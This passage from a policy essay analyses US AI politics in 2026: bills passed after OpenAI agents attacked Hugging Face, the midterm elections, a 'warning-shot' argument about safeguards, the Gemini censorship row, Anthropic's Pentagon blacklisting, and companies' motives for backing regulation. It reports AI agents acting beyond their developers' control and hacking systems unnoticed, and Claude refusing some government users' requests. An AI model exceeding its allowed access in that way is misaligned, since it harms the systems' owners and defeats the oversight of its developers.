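| FRONTIER Act | Draft on 4 June 2026, introduced on 23 July | The draft came five weeks earlier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Introduced ten days after the attack ended |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September 2026 | Later, but aimed at a much broader danger |
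| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September 2026 | Its sponsors cited the attack |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | October 2026 | Introduced amid alarm about rogue agents |

The FRONTIER Act, the most ambitious bill with sponsors from both parties, was formally introduced after the attack but can't have been a response to it, because Saxena dates an earlier draft to before the attack. It is less clear whether the AI Kill Switch Act was a response, because ten days is enough time to write a short bill. But the idea of a shutdown requirement was not new, since SB 1047 had contained a similar one in 2024.

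Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act has the clearest link to the attack. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the two sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, pointed to the attack as an example of AI systems hacking without a human noticing or intervening. Their bill is among the narrowest. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, work out how organisations can track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. It wouldn't set rules on whether a developer may test or release a dangerous model.

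Other proposals would make operators or developers liable for hacking by AI agents. Crowell & Moring describe two of them, Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Trahan's draft would cover harmful conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. American hacking law mostly punishes people who knowingly break into systems, so it is difficult to say whether it applies when nobody at the company intended the break-in.

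The attack seems to have most influenced demands for reporting. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that would require developers to report promptly when they lose control of agents or critical safeguards fail. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would also widen incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body, assessing the causes of such incidents and informing Congress's response.

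California already required incident reports before the attack, and the June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have extended that requirement nationwide, so this looks more like an existing trend speeding up than a new policy. The 48-hour request has no legal force, though the committee leaders who made it will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

Delay favoured the opponents of legislation. On 13 September the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The next day, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House took the recess anyway, and by early December Congress had passed none of the bills in the table.

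Europe's ban on nudification tools had advantages that these bills lack. It cost most providers little, its sponsors could attach it to legislation already in progress, and no one with the power to veto it was determined to stop it. The Legal 500 points out that American AI bills may also need to be attached to other legislation, such as the annual defence bill, which Congress always tries to pass. In November, after an attack by hundreds of AI agents, it also warned that comprehensive legislation might remain out of reach "absent a major AI incident", so its lawyers evidently did not consider that attack major enough.

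They may be right, but it is early to judge. Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years, which here means until July 2028. If single events seldom create an opportunity for policy change, the attack may matter mostly by making officials take the next one more seriously.

### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some supporters of regulation saw the result as a public verdict on AI, and an NBC exit poll seemed to support that view. Asked how much AI and data centres had mattered to their vote for Congress, 23 percent of voters chose "crucial" and another 33 percent chose "major".

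But the poll combined AI and data centres. Crowell & Moring say the answers were about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same percentages as being about data centres alone. A voter frightened by the attack on Hugging Face and one angry about an electricity bill could both have answered "crucial", so the result can't show that failed safeguards influenced anybody's vote.

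Other evidence suggests that local complaints mattered more. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent opposed having data centres built in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the reasons people gave in their own words. Environmental damage came first, at 28 percent, followed by quality of life at 15 percent. Broad distrust of AI and its industry accounted for 13 percent, and utility costs for 10 percent. Even the 13 percent would include people worried about jobs or the power of technology companies as well as people worried about safety. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) likewise names electricity prices, water use and jobs as the main concerns.

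Campaigns followed the same priorities. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) cites an NPR analysis that found candidates and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres. Of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, 40 passed, although the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of them were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or required approval. Cato generally opposes regulation, but its count is a fair reason not to treat each measure as separate evidence of national opinion.

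CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres nearby, while people who thought it would help society were more open to them. Distrust of AI may lead people to oppose data centres, or a plan to build one nearby may lead them to distrust AI. Asking voters separately about particular safety failures, before and after those failures, would have been more informative.

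The election record of groups that spent money on AI policy is no clearer. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic, backed 17 candidates for Congress, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, backed 48, of whom 41 won. Leading the Future often chose safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that voters preferred its position. The two groups opposed each other most visibly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where the candidate who wrote New York's AI law lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

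In Kingdon's terms, the election changed the politics stream regardless of why people voted as they did. It put people with ready proposals into office, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 in California. Legislators also act on what they believe voters want, so if they think fear of AI decided the election, they may pass safety rules even if electricity prices were the real cause.

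Still, the new Congress may respond first to the louder complaints about data centres. Six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. No bill on frontier AI safety had come close to that. Democrats will also remain at least 4 votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster. To override a veto on a party-line issue, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

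### The warning-shot argument

If legislatures mostly act after something goes wrong, safeguards that prevent small failures may delay a law until an enormous one occurs. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made part of this argument in September, when he complained to Saxena that Congress was waiting for documented harm, the same mistake it had made with social media. Wildeford made another part of it with his example of the Austin dam and his warning that the first big AI failure might be too large to learn from.

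The argument is most persuasive for safeguards that remove visible failures but not the underlying danger. For example, a developer might train a model to stop every kind of misbehaviour that testers notice. Users would see a well-behaved product and officials would see no reason to act, but the model might still do something terrible in an untested situation.

Safeguards that prevent small scandals but not catastrophes could increase the overall risk of catastrophe by delaying legislation. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent without a law and 0.2 percent with one. With weak safeguards, small scandals are common, and the legislature has a 25 percent chance of acting each year. With strong safeguards, scandals are rare, and that chance is only 5 percent. If the strong safeguards do nothing about catastrophes, the yearly risks over a decade add up to about 8.4 percent, compared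 with 5 percent under weak safeguards.

But if the strong safeguards also halve the risk of catastrophe before the law passes, the total falls to 4.4 percent, and they are better even on this narrow measure. They break even if they reduce that risk by a little over two-fifths. So the argument depends on whether the same safeguards prevent both small failures and large ones. Better isolation of agents in testing would help with both, but a filter against sexual images probably does little to stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

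The calculation leaves out the victims of the small failures. The children in the Grok images and the families of teenagers who died did not consent to being harmed for the sake of better laws. Those harms would count against weak safeguards even if they reliably led to good laws. They don't, as school shootings show, because a country can have many terrible events without changing the relevant law much.

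Failures also happen despite safeguards. OpenAI had a safety framework and meant to isolate its agents, but they still attacked Hugging Face. Developers say they can't prevent every jailbreak. Careful companies therefore probably won't leave legislators without examples of failure, at least for now. Stopping every visible failure would require much better safeguards than any company has demonstrated, and safeguards that good might also stop many failures that go unnoticed.

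Another problem is that rules passed after a scandal tend to cover only the kind of harm it exposed. The European ban covers sexual images of identifiable people and child abuse material, SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and the Stop Rogue AI Act covers agents. None of them addresses what a developer should do about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. By contrast, California enacted the broader duties in SB 53 after years of work by advocates and experts, without a catastrophe of the kind the law addresses. A smaller incident might help a law like SB 53 pass, but somebody would have to draft it beforehand and keep legislators from narrowing it to that incident.

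The claim that weak safeguards bring regulation sooner is a prediction about legislators, and it doesn't imply that anyone should weaken safeguards. A fire inspector can predict that a deadly fire will lead to a stricter building code without wanting the exits blocked. To recommend weaker safeguards, someone would also have to show that the failures would stay small and would lead to a law that prevents more harm than they caused. Nobody can control how large a failure becomes, and the record since 2025 gives little assurance that such a law would follow.

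Some of the political benefit may also be possible without the harm. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal the possibility of harm, so a failed test or near miss might serve as a warning if the public learned about it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models with their safeguards switched off, which lets officials see a danger while customers remain protected. The 48-hour reports that House Democrats requested could also provide such warnings, if companies include incidents that hurt nobody and Congress publishes what it can. These warnings would probably have less effect than a real disaster, because reporters would have no victims' stories to tell.

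## When officials object to the restrictions themselves

After the Grok images and the attack on Hugging Face, officials complained that AI companies restricted their products too little. Some American officials have also complained that companies restrict them too much. They accuse developers of building political censorship into chatbots and of telling the armed forces how they may use software they have bought. Both accusations have led to government rules that target the restrictions themselves rather than the dangers that led companies to adopt them.

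### Gemini and the charge of censorship

In February 2024 Google let the public generate pictures of people with its Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others got popes, Vikings and American founders of an obviously wrong race or sex. Google soon switched the feature off. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where that made no sense. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

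Only the refusals were restrictions in the strict sense, since the tuning changed what the pictures showed. Critics took both as proof that a company's employees could put their politics into a product without telling its users. That is a reasonable worry when a handful of companies answer so many of the public's questions. The worry has little to do with whether a model should explain how to culture a pathogen, but developers use similar training for both purposes and often call both "safety".

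The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, took up the complaint. In December 2024 its staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. It mainly criticized federal efforts against bias, "algorithmic discrimination" and misinformation. In March 2025 Jordan asked the 16 technology companies that had signed Biden's voluntary commitments for their communications with the administration about AI content. Those commitments covered both tests for biological and hacking risks and research on bias, so even a company that had signed because of the tests became part of an inquiry about censorship.

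Vice President JD Vance made this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He recalled image generators that had made George Washington Black, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. His examples of bad restrictions concerned history and politics, not weapons or hacking. But he also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, so listeners could easily have thought that biased images and safety rules were parts of the same problem.

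### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He cited the Gemini pictures and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are politically neutral and answer factual questions truthfully. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules, the vendor pays to remove the model.

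The order is milder than its title suggests. It covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It allows exceptions for national security systems, and vendors can comply by disclosing the instructions and specifications that shape their models' answers. In guidance that followed in December, the White House budget office mainly told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. The order was aimed at hidden restrictions and led to a disclosure duty. California's SB 53 also created a disclosure duty, for a very different reason.

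Neither principle clearly covers a refusal to help with a nerve agent. An official who objected to such a refusal would have to argue that keeping chemical weapons away from strangers is partisan.

### "Truthful outputs"

In December 2025 the censorship charge became part of the campaign against state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, Trump complained that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs", and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws.

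A lender might use a model that predicts that 8 percent of one group of borrowers and 5 percent of another will default. If a state makes the developer adjust the model until the two figures match, the lender no longer sees the original estimate, and under the order's theory the developer is deceiving the lender. That theory assumes the original estimate was accurate. If the model was trained on records that reflect past discrimination, the adjusted figure might be closer to the truth.

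The phrase fits safety restrictions badly. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are a truthful output, so a law that made models withhold them might fall under the literal wording, but withholding something openly doesn't deceive anyone. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit the phrase even less, because neither requires a model to say or refuse anything. Another clause in the order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and both laws depend on compulsory disclosure. The Gemini affair gave the campaign against state laws a popular grievance, but frontier safety laws would be more vulnerable to the argument about disclosure.

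### Did anyone keep speech and weapons apart?

In its written policies, the Trump administration mostly separated political topics from national security risks. On the day Trump signed the order on woke AI, the White House published an AI Action Plan. In it, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to examine frontier models for national security risks, including hacking and biological weapons.

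Officials were less careful in public. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from CAISI's name in June 2025, he said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Yet he kept the centre's work on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, so people who wanted the government to test for catastrophic risks kept most of the tests but had to describe them differently. Wired had reported in March that government instructions to the centre's research partners dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to work on reducing ideological bias.

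The public doesn't seem to have turned against safety rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Among Republicans the figure was 79 percent, more than a year after the Gemini pictures and a few months after Vance's speech. However, the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular on its own, and didn't mention chatbots' politics. A voter who disliked what Google did could still want rules against AI-designed pathogens and answer yes. The survey is good evidence that the censorship charge hadn't destroyed support for safety rules, but weaker evidence that voters had thought about how those rules differ from restrictions on political content.

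### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The complaint about government customers almost entirely concerned Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two reached an agreement worth up to $200 million.

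Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and attack it without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

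In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An official may be allowed to read any one public post or record. No agency has enough staff to read and combine them for the whole country, but a model could do much of that work.

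Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule on 9 January 2026. He instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The rule stops any vendor, not just Anthropic, from limiting lawful military use under these contracts, though companies can still restrict their public products.

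### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes as normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

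Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "woke", although the negotiators had not been arguing about the politics of Claude's answers. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater".

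Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
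|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A military procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

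In California, Judge Rita Lin found, based partly on officials' own words, that they had violated the First Amendment. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk Anthropic posed had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the government was discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with the company in several sensitive contexts, which made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage.

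The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) viewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a procurement decision, made because the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential and not because it supported more regulation of AI. On that view, a company can campaign for strict laws without losing government business, as long as it accepts the government's contract terms. If Lin is right, officials tried to cripple Anthropic partly because it publicly argued for limits.

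The D.C. Circuit considered safeguards inside the model as well as the contract. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic certainly does this, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, though he had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions". The majority pointed to times Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

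Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading they all "manipulate" their products. An official would still have to find that the refusals threatened national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. The law applies only to government supply chains, so officials couldn't use it to make a company remove safeguards from its public chatbot.

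Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary definition even though Congress's wording indicated a different kind of threat.

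On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, and the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their work for it.

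On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said its terms barred the military from using Claude for weapons development. But RedState, a conservative site that welcomed the Pentagon's victory, had reported that Anthropic allowed this.

### Who should decide on lawful uses?

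The Pentagon can make a strong case that a vendor shouldn't decide how the military uses its software. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can cut off the money, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not elected. Military software may contain parts from a dozen suppliers. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to check every list before an operation and hope that each supplier interpreted its list as the commander did. A company with different politics from Anthropic's might forbid the use of its software to defend a particular ally.

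The government also had a practical worry about depending on Anthropic. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for exceptions. Then an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but officials had reason to wonder whether it would object next time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to such uncertainty about a supplier the military depends on.

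These are good reasons for the Pentagon to use another supplier, but much weaker reasons to blacklist Anthropic. Lin stressed that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its AI vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The *Yale Journal on Regulation* notes that the department invoked a rarely used law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The government could reply that cancelling its own contract wouldn't have removed Claude from its contractors' products. That might justify banning Claude from military work, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Justice Department lawyers later retreated from that position, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department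 of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Anthropic's best case also starts from a supplier's freedom to decline work. The supplier's reasons for declining can be informative. A developer that says its model isn't reliable enough to choose human targets is warning customers about a product it has tested more than most of them have. The objection to surveillance is that some harmful surveillance is currently legal, so officials don't address it by saying they want only "lawful" uses.

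But a contract is a poor way to close a gap in the law. Anthropic's limits cover only its own models, and the Pentagon has other suppliers, so the company alone can at most delay a use it objects to and draw attention to it. A statute would cover every supplier. If Congress prohibited a type of surveillance, the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would no longer permit it. People who think elected officials should decide and people who think the law has a gap can therefore both ask Congress to act.

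### Bills that would settle the question

Several members of Congress tried to do so. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three bills from Democratic senators:

- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would restrict fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI in domestic surveillance.
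- Adam Schiff's HALO Act, introduced on 8 June, would give a human commander ultimate authority over any use of force involving AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and protect whistleblowers who report misuse.

Slotkin's bill comes closest to codifying Anthropic's limit on weapons. The limit on surveillance is harder to write into law. Schiff's bill, for example, would prohibit the military from acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. That would do little about Anthropic's main concern, surveillance that existing protections don't prevent.

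The text that has advanced furthest is milder. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which included rules on autonomous weapons based largely on a proposal by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the proposal. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The Pentagon would keep records of how it selected targets and a database of failures and near misses. AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

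The bill wouldn't give Anthropic what it wanted. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it would regulate a practice that Anthropic refused to support. The bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

Pentagon policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, and the committee's text repeats the phrase. Putting the requirement into law would still matter, because a defence secretary can change a policy without Congress's approval. The text also explains what the phrase requires, which the policy had never clearly done.

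It is unclear how much of this came from the dispute with Anthropic. Slotkin introduced her bill in the month after the ultimatum, and MeriTalk describes the two lawsuits as background to the bills. But Congress had other reasons to write rules for autonomous weapons. Members of both parties had sought a ban on nuclear launches by AI in 2023, and the military was using AI to process battlefield intelligence in the war with Iran. The dispute probably made the subject more urgent and put surveillance of Americans on the agenda.

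The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November. The House had passed its version 219 to 206 in July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says that version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents in the military. The Senate had failed to open debate on its version because Democrats objected to the bill's total spending and Trump's actions against Iran. If Congress doesn't finish this year, the rules may have a better chance in the next Congress because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Trump could still veto the bill.

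### Effects on safety regulation

The two conflicts don't seem to have weakened the main safety laws much. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the "truthful outputs" order, and Illinois passed its audit bill while Anthropic was in court. The administration kept working with Anthropic on hacking risks even after blacklisting it. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, and in June Trump signed his order on voluntary testing.

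The administration's behaviour makes more sense if officials care about whom a restriction binds. They objected to limits on contested speech and on their own use of AI, but wanted to keep dangerous hacking tools from foreigners and criminals. Within four months they punished Anthropic both for a restriction they considered too strict and, through export controls on Claude Fable 5, for a safeguard they considered too weak. Safety advocates can probably still win these officials' support for rules about weapons and hacking, but not for rules that constrain the officials themselves.

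The dispute won Anthropic unusual allies. Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported the company and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, retired military officers, a taxpayers' organisation and employees of OpenAI and Google. But many of them were defending a company's right to refuse the government, not AI regulation. A group that dislikes officials telling Anthropic what to sell may also oppose letting them decide which models OpenAI can release.

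Most of the new legislation regulates how the government uses AI, not how companies develop it. It would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, which is a gain for people worried about surveillance or autonomous weapons. But it does almost nothing about a developer that releases a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. The bills also came almost entirely from Democrats, and Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" company. If voters and legislators come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, it will be harder for broader bills to get the Republican votes they need, although the committee's agreement in June suggests that this hasn't happened yet on defence.

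The greatest harm may be that other companies never adopt restrictions of their own. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic survived and went public at a very high valuation, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but trade associations for government contractors expressed a similar fear. If other developers drop their limits on government use to avoid the same treatment, legislators will have fewer examples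 to copy, and the public may hear less about uses that the law doesn't yet cover.

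## Restricted companies as advocates of regulation

A company that restricts its products can lose customers to rivals that don't. It can then drop the restrictions or ask for a law that imposes them on everyone. Anthropic has asked for such laws since 2025. OpenAI, which opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Critics suspect both companies want protection from smaller competitors.

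### Why a company might want a law

Suppose two firms sell similar AI models, and a safeguard costs each firm that uses it 5 units a year. A firm without the safeguard has a cheaper model that refuses less, so it wins 8 units of business from a rival that has the safeguard. If only one firm has the safeguard, that firm loses 13 units and its rival gains 8. Whatever its rival does, each firm is 13 units better off without the safeguard, so both drop it.

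On these numbers alone, neither firm wants a law, because it would cost each of them 5 units and gain them nothing. They need another reason to want one, such as fear of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. Suppose the risk of such an accident costs each firm another 10 units a year if either of them lacks the safeguard.

| Who has the safeguard | Result for firm A | Result for firm B |
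|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 |
| Only A | −23 | −2 |
| Only B | −2 | −23 |
| Neither | −10 | −10 |

Each firm still does better by dropping the safeguard, so without a law both end up with −10. A law would leave both with −5, so both should support it. This holds only if the accident risk lowers each firm's payoff by between 5 and 13 units. Below 5, they would rather take the risk. Above 13, each firm would keep the safeguard as long as the other did, so they might not need a law.

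The example assumes that the firms are the same size, that the safeguard costs them the same, and that customers won't pay extra for it. It also assumes that the law covers every competitor and adds no paperwork. A foreign rival outside the law's reach could still take business from both firms.

Suppose firm A keeps its safeguard whatever happens, out of conviction or because dropping it would be embarrassing, while firm B has none. A law would improve A's result from −23 to −5 and worsen B's from −2 to −5. So the company that already restricts itself has the most to gain from a law, and its less careful rival has a reason to oppose one.

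A law can also help large firms by driving out smaller competitors. If a third, much smaller firm makes a profit of only 4 units a year, a compulsory safeguard costing 5 would put it out of business, and A and B could divide its customers. They might then support the law even if the safeguard did no good. One way to check for this motive is to see whether the law a company supports covers small firms.

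### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of such alliances in a 1983 essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In parts of the American South, Baptists had moral reasons for supporting laws against Sunday alcohol sales, and politicians could repeat those reasons in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle thought that many regulations last because they have both kinds of supporter.

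Baptists and bootleggers both want liquor stores closed, but bootleggers don't want the police to start arresting bootleggers. Similarly, an AI company acting like a bootlegger would support rules that burden its competitors but try to keep the government from enforcing them strictly against itself.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. Andreessen has a commercial interest too, since his firm invests in AI start-ups, some of which might have to follow the rules.

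Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile commentary on OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the same charge using the history of meat inspection. Large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them regain access to European markets. When Congress strengthened inspection in 1906, they mostly fought over who would pay for it, and they got the Treasury to pay for the inspectors. Smaller packers had to meet the same requirements. But people who ate the meat may have benefited too. Self-interested support for a law is a good reason to read the law carefully, but it doesn't show that the law is bad.

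### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models. But in August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that Congress should make the rules instead. Wiener pointed out that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving away.

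By March 2025, leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill covered disasters in which AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, including through chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

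OpenAI then changed its position. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the danger demanded more than voluntary commitments. He asked Congress to pass national rules before it adjourned, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* went further, reporting that the company had lobbied against some of them.

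Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what AI models can do. OpenAI had other reasons too. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which made an accident that would hurt the whole industry look much more likely. It had just restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, so it had more to lose if a rival didn't do the same. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, when a reputation for recklessness could be expensive. The timing fits all of these explanations.

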